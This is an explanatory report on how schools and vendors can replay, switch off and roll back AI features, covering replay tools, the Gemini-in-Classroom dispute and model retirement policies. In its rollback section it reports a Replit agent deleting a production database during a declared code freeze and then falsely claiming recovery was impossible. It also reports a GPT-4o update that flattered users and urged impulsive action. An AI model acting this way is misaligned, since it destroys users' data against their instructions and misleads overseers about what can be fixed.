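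The same arithmetic applies to repairs. If the vendor changed nothing, 20 test runs would still show no fault about two times in three. After 150 clean runs, the school can be reasonably confident that the fault occurs in less than 2 per cent of conversations, but it would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 1,000. At two minutes each, typing the conversation 150 times takes five hours, so in practice the vendor has to automate the test. The vendor should also run the unrepaired version in the same way, because if that shows no fault either, the test is not reproducing the problem.

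Agents that work in many steps are harder to test. *Repair or Resample* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 536 failures from systems of several cooperating agents on web tasks and restarted each task at temperature zero. The same failure returned in 68 per cent of reruns, but in all three attempts for only 41 per cent of cases. None of the three repair methods that restarted the whole task succeeded in more than 6.9 per cent of cases within three attempts, so most of the reruns that avoided the original failure apparently failed in some other way. A vendor that reports it could not reproduce a problem may have seen a different failure instead.

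### Recorded stand-ins for the tools

During a replay, the software has to intercept each tool call and return the recorded result, so that nothing reaches the outside world. If the tutor emails a teacher whenever a pupil mentions skipping meals, replaying a conversation from October 150 times with the real tools connected could send the teacher 150 emails.

These stand-ins also keep the inputs constant. Luan and colleagues played back the recorded steps up to a chosen point and ran the agents live only from there. The original failure then recurred in 81 per cent of runs instead of 68 per cent. It recurred in all three attempts for 52 per cent of cases instead of 41 per cent.

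A recording contains results only for the requests the agent made at the time. If a live model searches for something new during a replay, no recorded result exists, and inventing one would spoil the test. Luan and colleagues' system compares each request with the recorded one and stops if they differ.

Replacing everything with recordings also makes it impossible to test a repair. If the vendor rewrites the moderation filter but the playback returns the filter's October result, the new filter never runs. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this by letting the tester choose which parts run live. The vendor could play back the tutor's October reply, run only the new filter on it, and see whether the filter now flags it.

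Chawla and Koul tested the method on six small incidents, including one in which an agent read a request to sell about $1,000 of shares as an order to sell 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, their tests failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. Tests that played everything back failed both versions every time. The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests themselves and used simulated models, so the result shows that the mechanism works but doesn't show how many faults it would catch in a real product. Each recording also tests only one input, so a new filter might catch the girl's exact conversation but miss the same advice in different words.

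A tool under repair must run live during a replay. If it deletes files or sends messages, Chawla and Koul recommend connecting it to a sandbox, an isolated copy where its actions do no harm.

### NovaFabric

NovaFabric, an open-source recorder for AI agents, combines several of these functions. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's October 2026 report of the same name describes version 0.107.0 and labels each function as working, experimental, planned or a future design.

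NovaFabric intercepts an agent's calls to models and tools and writes each run to a folder called a Run Capsule. The capsule contains the requests and responses, details of the computing environment and, where NovaFabric observes them, file changes, network activity and human approvals. NovaFabric can then seal the capsule by signing a list of the files' hashes, adding a timestamp from an outside authority and entering the seal in an append-only log. Anyone who checks a sealed capsule can detect a changed file. But sealing is optional, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges in a September evaluation that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record.

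NovaFabric also compares two runs by pairing their model and tool calls and listing what changed, including settings such as temperature. In the September evaluation, it found all 140 single changes that Seyedkazemi Ardebili planted in test records, with no false reports.

The October version has five replay modes, and only the last two run the agent's program again:

| Mode | What it does | Developer's label |
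|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Displays the record | Works today |
| Semantic | Scores recorded responses by how similar their wording is | Works today |
| Exact | Reports whether the record meets the conditions for an exact rerun | Works today |
| Mocked | Runs the program with recorded model and tool results | Works today; experimental for some kinds of tool |
| Intervention | Runs the program with some recorded results changed | Experimental |

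The names of the two modes are misleading. In the September paper, "exact" meant running the same model again in the same environment, and "semantic" meant running a possibly different model and comparing the meaning of its answers. A buyer who had read only that paper would expect either mode to rerun the interaction, but would get a report on the original run.

The September evaluation also shows why a school should ask for test results as well as labels. It covered ten scenarios on an earlier release. Mocked replay made no live model calls in any of them, but only two replays finished. The other eight stalled because NovaFabric replaced the model's answers but not the tools' results, so the program tried to contact real machines. The replay reports still counted the tool calls as replaced. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has since corrected the count and added recorded results for many tools, but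 has not repeated the evaluation.

By default, mocked replay now stops when a call does not match the recording, and an operator must give explicit permission before a tool that could change something runs live. NovaFabric reports network connections during a replay but does not block them, so an institution should run replays on an isolated machine.

For schools, the most serious limit is how much the program stores. It keeps the full text of prompts and responses at every recording level, including the one called "minimal". Its scanner removes access keys that fit known patterns, but it misses passwords and personal data in general. The operator has to add a separate tool to mask personal data. Planned work includes making the recording levels apply to this text and adding a mode that does not proceed without a seal. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes the project as beta, and the capsule format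 is not yet final.

### What the school can do without the vendor

A school can display a past conversation on its own if the product gives it transcripts, and it can rerun one by typing the same messages into a test account. If the vendor supplies a sealed NovaFabric export, the school can also check the signatures. It needs to get the vendor's public key separately and in advance, because checking against the key inside the export shows only that the file is internally consistent.

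Playback requires the vendor's help, because only the vendor has the product's code, the October system prompt and the stored copies of retrieved documents. The school cannot install a recorder in a service that runs on somebody else's computers, but its contract can require the vendor to perform a playback on request, with the tools replaced and a member of the district's staff watching. A rerun on the October model also requires the model developer to have kept that model available.

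A university or hospital that builds its own assistant on a developer's programming interface can do more because it controls the surrounding software. It can route the calls through a recorder such as NovaFabric and play them back without asking anyone. If it runs an open model on its own hardware, it may be able to reproduce an answer exactly. *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact replay from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. But the original answer must have come from the same setup. If a hospital normally processes requests from 50 staff in shared batches, repeating one nurse's question alone may give a different answer, unless the hospital has installed routines like those Thinking Machines wrote.

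## Can an institution switch off one AI feature and keep the product?

The vendor may need weeks to find out why the tutor told a 12-year-old to skip breakfast and lunch. Until then, the school wants to turn off open-ended chat but keep the mathematics exercises. Whether it can depends on where the off switch is.

### Where the switch can sit

| Level | Who controls it | What it catches | What it misses |
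|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer or vendor | Every part of the product that uses the same model and instructions | Questions in unexpected wording; instructions that the model fails to follow |
| Vendor feature flag | Vendor | Every attempt to use the function, if all routes check the flag | Routes that the vendor forgot; similar functions in other products |
| Tenant policy | The institution's administrators | Students signed in to school accounts, at school or at home | Personal accounts; functions that the vendor left out of the console |
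| User group | The institution's administrators | Chosen classes, ages or roles | Students whom the directory lists in the wrong group |
| Browser or device | The institution's IT staff | School-issued devices, even without the vendor's help | Students' own phones and computers |
| Network filter | IT staff or a filtering company | Any device on the school's network | Mobile data; functions that share an address with something the school needs |

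A feature flag is a setting in the vendor's code that controls whether a function runs. When the flag for open-ended chat is off, the software never passes the girl's question to the model. An instruction in the system prompt, such as "do not give advice about diets", is weaker because the model still receives the question and follows the instruction only most of the time.

A teaching mode that students can leave is even weaker. The school version of Google's Gemini chatbot has a Guided Learning mode that is meant to lead students through a problem step by step. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, tested the chatbot in January 2026. According to Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, students could easily switch out of the mode, and the chatbot would write whole essays when asked.

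Browser extensions often hide a function without stopping it. If an extension removes an AI answer after the page has loaded, the student's question has already reached the vendor, and the model may have answered it. Hiding the answer is enough for a teacher who wants students to read the sources themselves, but not for a privacy officer who wants to keep students' questions from reaching the model.

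Network filters work best when a feature has its own web address. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above many search results, is part of the results page, so blocking that page's address also blocks search. To remove only the summary, the filter has to read and alter the page, which requires decrypting the traffic or installing software in the browser.

### What counts as off

A school can rely on a switch if it has five properties:

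- It covers every route to the function. Students may be able to open the tutor's chat from the home page, from a help button inside an exercise and from a phone app.
- It takes effect within a stated time. An app that reads its settings only at sign-in may keep chat running until the student signs out.
- It stays off until the school turns the function back on, including through updates. Khanmigo's Focus mode, which ends after four hours at most, fails this test.
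- It leaves the rest of the product working. The exercises should still load, mark answers and save the student's progress.
- Somebody can verify it from a student's device. The console shows which setting an administrator chose, and only the student's screen shows whether the setting worked.

These requirements are stricter than a general requirement that an AI system can be stopped, such as the one the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk uses. An institution could meet the general requirement by stopping everything, including the exercises.

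### Gemini arrives in Google Classroom

Between August and December 2026, a dispute between Google and American schools tested most of these properties. It began in Google Classroom, software that many teachers use to hand out and collect work. Google says more than 150 million students and teachers use it worldwide.

In a notice dated 4 August, Google (2026) told administrators that it would open the Gemini tab in Classroom to students of all ages, starting on 10 August on the web and a week later on mobile devices. The tab had previously been available only to students aged 18 and over. Students could use it to turn class materials into flashcards, practice quizzes and study guides. The change applied where administrators had already given students access to the Gemini app or to Gemini Notebook, a tool for working with chosen documents. If an administrator had turned the tab off for students,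 it stayed off.

According to the notice, a student would see the tab's functions if

student role AND Gemini in Classroom on AND (Gemini app on OR Gemini Notebook on)

A district that turned off only the Gemini app would therefore have kept the tab, with its Notebook functions, for any student who had Notebook, and one that turned off only the tab would have kept the app. An administrator who wanted to exclude only students under 18 had to put them in an organisational unit, Google's name for a group of accounts with common settings. In a final-year class of 17- and 18-year-olds, somebody would have to update that group as students turned 18.

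The staggered launch also made it harder to check whether the function was off. An administrator who saw no tab on a student's phone on 12 August might have concluded that it was off, when it had not reached phones yet.

Jiang (2026) reports in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* that Google defended the rollout by saying it had announced the plan in June and that districts could turn Gemini off at any time. But much of that notice period fell in the summer holidays, and several administrators learned of the change only afterwards. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, objected that districts normally have time to weigh a new function before students get it. This time they had to decide almost immediately whether to prohibit it.

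Michael Martin, the new principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, heard about the change from a news story. Jiang reports that Gemini is off at Plymouth because the teachers as a whole have had no training in it. But the photographs with the article show a social studies class there using the Gemini app for the first time on 28 August. Jiang does not explain the discrepancy, but the school may have turned off the Classroom tab and left the app on, which is easy to do when one chatbot has several switches. Tammy Wincup, whose company Securly sells web filters to schools, compared finding all the places where students can use Gemini to playing "whack-a-mole" in comments to Jiang.

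### The New York and Los Angeles moratoriums

In early September, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that students use directly in elementary and middle schools. Los Angeles restricted use by students of all ages for the 2026–27 school year.

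The Los Angeles school district had previously let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they had completed lessons in digital citizenship and reviewed its policy on responsible use (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). The district withdrew that permission while a new committee worked on safeguards.

A district that declares a moratorium on student use of AI still has to find the settings that enforce it. Los Angeles had already disabled AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google search, on students' school-issued devices at the start of the school year, but left it on for staff. AI Overview, which shows generated answers in ordinary search results, apparently stayed on for students until mid-November, so they could still see those answers for about ten weeks while under a ban on generative AI.

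In August, no parent, administrator or student could turn off the AI inside Google search. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) described turning off generative AI for a whole district as very difficult and perhaps impossible. The AI's answers were part of the reason for concern. Torney reports that in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm, which included missing signs of suicide risk.

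### Google ties search to AI

Pressure on Google grew through the autumn. Keith (2026) reports in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* that on 28 October a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the company to explain its research. On 3 November, Google announced new defaults. Chris Phillips, its vice-president for education, presented them in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) as a development of the company's approach to school controls.

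Google Search, Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom would be "entirely off" for primary and secondary school students' accounts until administrators turned them on, according to a passage quoted in Schwartz's *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (2026). Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* reports that the change would begin in early 2027. AFP's *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (2026) describes a worldwide rollout starting in the United States, for which Google had not yet set a date.

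This was the default that critics had wanted for the chatbot in August. For search, though, Phillips told reporters that schools wanting AI off "have the choice to not have Search on at all", according to LA School Report's *New AI 'Ultimatum' Sparks Concern Over Google's Power in California Schools*. Google then clarified that a school could refuse the separate products, Gemini and Gemini Notebook, and still have search, but could not have search without AI Overview and AI Mode.

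Politicians reacted angrily. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts asked the company to reverse the policy and set 30 November as the deadline for a reply. At a Los Angeles school board committee meeting on 13 November, board member Kelly Gonez called the announcement an effort to "hold school districts hostage", as Merod (2026) reports in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*

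By the following Monday, AI Overview had disappeared from Los Angeles students' school devices without an announcement from the district. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) infer in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that the district probably used a third-party tool. The district called the suspension temporary and told the reporters it wanted students' experiences to be "age-appropriate and safe".

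Parents verified the change before the district confirmed it, by filming their children's laptop screens at the request of the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens LA. The clips showed searches without AI Overview. This is the right kind of check, but as with reruns of a faulty tutor, it takes several tries, because Google does not generate a summary for every query. If summaries normally appeared for 60 per cent of a parent's test searches, a parent who ran one search would miss a failed switch 40 per cent of the time. With five searches, that would fall to about 1 per cent. The videos also could not show how the district had removed the summaries or how long the block would last.

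### Can search work without the AI?

Phillips argued that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Google says that AI Overview is now an integral part of search and that it cannot separate the two. Instead, it offered schools another form of AI, a Guided Learning version of search that is still in a pilot and is meant to take students through a problem step by step. The tests of Guided Learning in the Gemini chatbot do not establish how well the search version will work, but they are a reason to check whether students can leave it.

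Several districts and companies had already removed the summaries on their own. Months before the November announcement, Fairfax County in Virginia built a browser plug-in that hides AI-generated answers in students' search results. Niles Community Schools in Michigan published a free Chrome extension that removes both AI Overview and AI Mode and leaves the traditional results in place. Any district can use Google's administration console to install the extension on all its managed browsers and prevent students from turning it off. Securly announced on 4 November that its filter blocked both features.

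With the workarounds, students can use the results page without seeing the summary. Google may also use AI to interpret a query or rank the pages, so the workarounds don't show that its search engine could run without any AI. But the districts' moratoriums concern generative AI that students use, and parents have asked for something like the search page of 2024. A district could accept AI in the ranking and still refuse a generated answer at the top of the page.

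In November, hundreds of Google employees made much the same request, petitioning the company's leaders to let schools refuse the AI features and still keep search. Ortutay and colleagues do not report how many of the signatories work on search, and removing AI Overview properly might still cost Google money or make search worse in ways an outsider cannot judge. Rubin suggests that the question for districts may be who should have to separate the AI features from search.

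At present the districts switch off the summary themselves, with tools that break easily. An extension recognises the summary by the structure of the page, so it can stop working when Google redesigns the page. The instructions for the Niles extension warn that such changes are frequent. When an extension breaks, the summary comes back without an alert, and the district finds out only if somebody notices. A switch provided by Google would avoid this problem, because Google's engineers could update the switch and the page together.

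Some education nonprofits defend the November policy. They think Google finally gave districts the off switch they had asked for, then explained it badly. Wincup was also surprised by how strong the reaction was, since schools have adapted general-purpose products for decades. Her company earns money from that work, so it has less reason to mind the work than a small district does.

The Los Angeles school district could instead switch to another search engine. Jack Kelanic, its chief information officer, told the board's committee, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." New York and Chicago were also considering other search engines. The change is quick, but the new engine may also generate answers, and students can still type in Google's address unless the district blocks it. Replacing Chromebooks, the cheap laptops that run Google's software, would take far longer.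 Parents suing Google say Chromebooks are in about 80 per cent of American classrooms.

### The dispute in December

The parents, from eight states, filed their lawsuit on 1 December in a federal court in Texas. According to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), they are not seeking money, only an order that Google "eliminate" Gemini from its education products. Google said it would review the claims and that it already gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. Such an order would remove Gemini even from districts that want it, and it would not give any district a new way to switch the feature off.

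The same week, 39 Democrats in Congress asked the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. Their letter accused Google of using its dominance in search to push Guided Learning into classrooms ahead of competitors' tutoring products. Because this argument is about competition, it could lead regulators to examine the bundle itself even if nobody proves that the AI harms children. Google's policy was still in place at the beginning of December.

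### Bundles, defaults and inherited permissions

When AI features are bundled, a school that objects to one has to switch off others with it. Search is the extreme case, but bundling also happens inside a single chatbot. Torney reports that once Gemini is on, administrators cannot stop students from using it to talk about personal, emotional or mental health topics. A school that wants flashcards has to accept those conversations as well. In the girl's case, if the tutor has one switch for "AI chat", turning off its advice about food might also turn off its mathematics hints.

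When a vendor launches a feature switched on, the institution has to do the work of switching it off. An administrator who reads every notice has the same choice under either default, but if nobody reads the notice, the school keeps the vendor's setting. Torney describes the August launch as defaulting "to adoption rather than permission". Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, by contrast, is off in schools until an administrator turns it on for students aged 13 or over.

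Turning a bundle off by default can also cause trouble when it contains something essential. If a small district misses the November announcement, its students may find one day in 2027 that Google Search is unavailable, leaving teachers to rearrange any research lessons they had planned.

The August launch also shows how an old permission can apply to a new function. Before then, a district could leave the Gemini in Classroom setting on without much thought, because only students aged 18 and over could use the tab. After 10 August, the same setting let 11-year-olds use the tab if they had access to Gemini or Notebook, even though no administrator had changed anything. A log of only the district's own configuration changes would have no entry for that date, so the log also has to record when the vendor changes what a setting covers.

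Google search has gained functions in a similar way. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* describes a setting that lets search use a student's past queries about science to adapt its explanations, and also draw on saved activity from other Google services and on general location. Torney reports that Google was adding the setting to all accounts, including those of pupils under 18, on an opt-out basis. Users can turn off the saved history, and Google says it does not use that history to train generative AI models. Still, a district that approved a search engine some years ago may now have one that stores each child's searches.

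A contract can limit this by requiring the vendor to treat any function that reaches new age groups, uses new data or produces a new kind of output as off until the institution approves it. Patricia Burch, a professor of education at the University of Southern California, told Rubin that the important decisions come earlier, in product design and contract negotiations. Some of the contract terms that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, has drawn up for AI vendors are consistent with this view. Los Angeles could block AI Overview because the district is large and has an IT department, but a district with one technician needs the vendor to provide an off switch.

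### Where use goes after a ban

Students can still use chatbots after a school switches off its own. Martin, the principal in Ohio, said nearly all his students already had access to AI through their smartphones. The teen version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in August runs on personal accounts, which a district cannot manage. The Los Angeles ban applies to school devices.

Displacement means that students carry on with the same use somewhere else. Martin's remark shows that they had the opportunity, but one principal's impression of who has access cannot show how many students switched to their phones because of a ban. A survey by Common Sense Media cannot show this either. It found that about three-quarters of American teenagers and tweens use or interact with AI summaries in search results, but many of them would have done so at home anyway.

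A district that relies on its own logs can overestimate how much a ban reduces chatbot use. Suppose students held 5,000 conversations a week with the school's tutor and, after a ban, moved 2,000 of them to their own phones. Total use would fall by 60 per cent, but the logs would show a fall of 100 per cent. Those 2,000 conversations would also happen without the school's filters or alerts. If the girl had asked a chatbot on her own phone how to get fitter, her teacher would have had no transcript and the school nothing to investigate.

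To measure displacement, researchers would have to ask students about their AI use on personal devices before and after a ban, and compare the change with that in similar schools without one. New York's moratorium offers a possible comparison because it applies only through eighth grade. If personal use rose more among eighth-graders than among ninth-graders, displacement would be one explanation. The comparison would be imperfect because ninth-graders have just moved to a new school with different homework.

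A ban could still serve a purpose if some students switched to AI tools outside school. A school may want to stop using AI in its own lessons even if it cannot control what students do at home, just as it can forbid calculators in an examination. But the district should not report the fall in logged use as a fall in students' overall use of AI.

### What switching off costs

Turning off Gemini and Notebook in Classroom takes away practice quizzes, study guides and audio summaries of class materials. Turning off Google Search takes away what Markey called a critical research tool. A ban also removes some of the occasions for teachers to talk with students about how to use AI well, a conversation Torney worries most teenagers have probably never had. Martin described the difference between students as "who is learning to use AI", since nearly all of them have it.

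Losing an AI feature affects some students more than others. An audio summary may be a convenience for most of a class but the main way into a long text for a student with dyslexia. Speech recognition, live captions and automatic image descriptions also rely on AI, although few people have them in mind when they call for a ban on chatbots. If a vendor puts these features and chat behind one switch marked "AI", a school that turns it off to stop open-ended chat could also take captions away from a deaf student.

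In the United States, a disabled student's individualised education programme, a legally binding plan for their schooling, can require the school to provide assistive technology. The district should therefore check whether any student's plan depends on a feature before disabling it. Special education staff are more likely to know this than the IT department.

User groups let an institution switch off a feature for some people and keep it for others. Los Angeles disabled AI Mode for students but kept it for staff, and a district could similarly keep audio summaries for the students who need them. Shameka Joyner, an elementary school principal in North Carolina, argues that access should depend on a student's cognitive ability and academic skills as well as age, which would also require small groups. The district should give such groups neutral names, because a list called "dyslexia exemptions"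 would disclose students' disability to everyone who can see the directory.

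## What can be rolled back, and what cannot?

Switching off open-ended chat prevents the tutor from telling anyone else to skip meals, but it doesn't remove the false note in the tutor's memory that the girl is an 18-year-old wrestler, or any message the tutor has already sent. To undo such effects, the school or the vendor has to restore an earlier state, which somebody usually must have saved beforehand.

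| What to roll back | What somebody must have saved | Who can restore it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The old model, still running somewhere | The developer, or the vendor while the developer still offers it | Whatever people did on the faulty version's advice |
| System prompt and settings | Every earlier version, with dates | The vendor for the prompt, the institution for its own settings | Conversations held under the wrong instructions |
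| Stored memory | Each note's earlier wording and its source | The vendor, or the user if the product shows saved notes | Summaries and decisions based on the false note |
| Data the system changed | The old values and a list of the changes | Whoever runs the database | Copies that people or other systems have taken |
| Actions in the outside world | A list of every message or order the system sent | Nobody; staff can only correct or compensate | The original message and its consequences |

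### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic (too eager to please). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

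OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear to the company from user feedback and its own monitoring that there was a problem. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday they began returning everyone to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty model for around five days.

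OpenAI's tests had missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' response. Its early assessment was that several changes had each looked helpful alone but worked badly together. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

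OpenAI decided on the rollback and carried it out, and its account describes no way for a customer to go back sooner. If a university counsellor had noticed the change on the Friday, the university could have complained to OpenAI or told students to stop using ChatGPT, but it could not have restored the old model. The university might not have known that OpenAI had updated the model, since OpenAI did not announce the update prominently and later admitted that its release notes had said too little.

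### Version pinning and retirement

A vendor that builds on a developer's programming interface has more control because it can pin a version, for example by requesting the GPT-4.1 released on 14 April 2025 instead of whichever model is newest. If a later version behaves badly, the vendor can switch back by changing the model name in its requests, as long as the developer still runs the old version.

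The notice periods below come from the retirement policies of OpenAI and Microsoft, from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and from Google's announcements collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Microsoft appears because it offers models from OpenAI and other companies through its own cloud.

| Company | Notice it promises | Recent example | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|---|
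| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: announced 14 October 2026, ends 14 January 2027 | The model stops accepting requests |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: announced 23 November 2026, ends 22 January 2027 | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models, which normally last 18 months | Two GPT-4o versions: ended 31 March 2026 | Standard deployments move to a newer model unless the customer has refused upgrades |
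| Google | Varies by model | Gemini 4 Argon: announced 1 December 2026, ends 15 December | Requests go to Gemini 4 Carbon |

OpenAI gave half as much notice for GPT-4.1 as its policy promises for generally available models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice, but Anthropic has since shortened that period. With sixty days' notice, the vendor has less than a school term to test the replacement, rewrite its prompts and tell its customers.

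Retirement dates also depend on who hosts the model. Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date. A school that asks its vendor which model the tutor uses should also ask which company hosts that model.

Google weakens pinning in a different way, because the old name keeps working but leads to another model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash eight weeks later, on 8 October. On 18 September, it said it would serve its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice", but on 2 November it announced that requests for two of them would go to newer models from 1 December. A log that records only the model name the vendor requested would show no change on any of these dates.

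Microsoft lets customers set a standard deployment to upgrade when a new default appears, to upgrade only when the old version retires, or never to upgrade, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. Stopping may be safer than an untested change for a tutor, but it could be worse for a moderation filter if the tutor keeps running without it. MagicSchool's self-harm check, for example, used Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic promised not to retire before 15 October 2026. That date has passed, so a vendor that still depends on the model could have only 60 days to find and test a replacement.

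A retired model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights (the numbers that training produces) and hopes to make old models available again at some point. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown. That might help a large vendor, but a single school district is unlikely to get either company to restart a model for one investigation.

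Rolling back may be a mistake even when the old version is available. Suppose the vendor changed models on 19 October, two weeks after the tutor gave the girl its advice, and the new model no longer recommends skipping meals. Rolling back would then restore the fault. Older models can also lack safety fixes, and both OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire a model faster for safety or security reasons. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 may also have been flawed. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to sycophancy and to reinforcing delusions. Before a rollback, the vendor should run the old version through the same tests it would use for a repair.

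### Prompts and settings

A system prompt is only text, so a vendor that has kept an earlier version can restore it quickly. OpenAI changed the prompt on the Sunday night, before it began the slower work of replacing the model.

The vendor needs its own copies, though. OpenAI used to let developers store reusable prompts with it, but in June 2026 it announced that it would shut this service down on 30 November and told them to move the text into their own code. A restored prompt or setting can also be incompatible with the rest of the system. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject requests that set a temperature other than the default, so if a vendor restores its old settings but keeps the new model, every request may fail. The vendor has to save the prompt, the settings and the model's name together, as one tested combination.

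The institution can restore its own settings if it has a dated record of them. It should compare that record with the current settings before restoring everything, because the record may include permissions that somebody has since withdrawn. If a technician left in October, restoring September's settings would give the technician's account its administrator rights back. Agents have a similar problem, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls "authority resurrection". *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that restoring an agent's saved state can revive an authority that was meant to expire, such as a teacher's approval for a single lesson.

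### Stored memory

Deleting the note about the wrestler is easy once somebody has found it. But the tutor may have used it to write other notes, such as "prefers high-protein meal plans", and these survive unless the vendor has recorded which notes were based on which others. The vendor could instead restore the tutor's whole memory of the girl from before her brother used the account. That would remove the false notes, but also everything useful the tutor had saved since, such as a note that she has difficulty with fractions.

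A deleted note can come back through the old conversation. Shah and Kathrotia say that a complete rollback has to remove or mark the abandoned part of the stored conversation so that the software cannot load it again. It also has to deal with the model's cache, the intermediate calculations that a server keeps to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every reply. They cite tests on seven families of open models in which leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed all 25.

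Those cases were a test set, so 25 in 63 is not the rate in ordinary products. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly where a server keeps the same session open after a rollback. The vendor can reduce the risk by starting a new session whenever it corrects a memory.

### The deleted database at Replit

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The agent still deleted his production database, which held his live data.

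In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit's agent then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried anyway, and wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune gives a somewhat different account, in which he recovered the data manually.

Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. A language model can make confident claims about backups without checking whether any exist. If a school's agent reports that records are permanently lost, staff should ask the vendor to check whether they can be recovered before re-entering them.

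Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had started separating development databases, where the agent can experiment, from production databases, and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. According to NDTV, he also said that Replit had backups that users could restore with one click, which the agent evidently had not told Lemkin.

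According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, rolling back to an earlier point also reversed the user's later edits, later database changes and the "AI conversation context". A rollback could therefore erase legitimate work along with the damage. It could also remove the conversation that an investigator needs, so staff should export the logs first.

### An agent that changes grades and emails families

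Suppose a school lets an agent manage its gradebook. At 16:00 on a Friday, the agent wrongly applies a late penalty to 40 science grades. At 16:05, it emails the 25 families whose children have fallen below the pass mark. On Monday morning, teachers enter 60 new grades and correct three of the 40 by hand. At 11:30, the head of science discovers the mistake.

The school has a snapshot, a complete copy of the gradebook from 15:55 on Friday. Restoring it would reverse all 40 penalties but also delete the 60 new grades and overwrite the three corrections.

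A better method is to undo only the agent's changes. For each of the 40 grades, the software needs the old value and the value the agent wrote. If the grade still equals the agent's value, the software restores the old one. This repairs 37 grades. The other three no longer match, so the software leaves them for the teacher to check. The 60 new grades stay as they are.

Restoring a snapshot cannot recall the emails, so the school needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one. Here, the school would send the same 25 families an apology and the correct grade. To do this, it must have kept the list of recipients and the text of the original emails.

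The order of the corrections also matters. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that reverses dependent actions before the actions they depend on. The emails depended on the grades, so that system would correct the emails first. This rule is sensible for software, but the school should restore the grades before it writes to the families. Otherwise, a parent who read the correction and immediately opened the gradebook would still see the wrong grade.

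Some effects will remain. A parent may have cancelled a child's weekend trip because of the email. If another program used Sunday's grades to decide who could play in a school match, someone has to redo that decision. And if one of the emails went to the wrong family, that family will still know what it learned about another child, even after a correction.

If the school also restores the agent's own state from 15:55 on Friday, the agent will have no record of the emails and may send them all again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that several research groups found this kind of repetition in 2026. One remedy, a system called ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible actions and checks it after every restore. The log must be stored outside the snapshot, or the rollback will erase it too.

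### How well undo systems work

Computer scientists developed compensating actions for databases long before AI agents existed. In the saga pattern, a program divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that reverses it. If the job fails partway through, the program runs the compensating actions for the steps it has completed. Recent research applies the same idea to agents.

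*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines snapshots with a way to undo individual changes. The system takes a snapshot of the files and running programs on the agent's own machine. It cannot do that for a database on somebody else's server, so it places an intermediary between the agent and the database. For every change, the intermediary saves the old rows, makes the change and records which rows it affected. The three steps succeed or fail together, so the system never makes a change without saving the means to undo it. During a rollback, the system undoes the changes in reverse order. It blocks any request it has no way to reverse.

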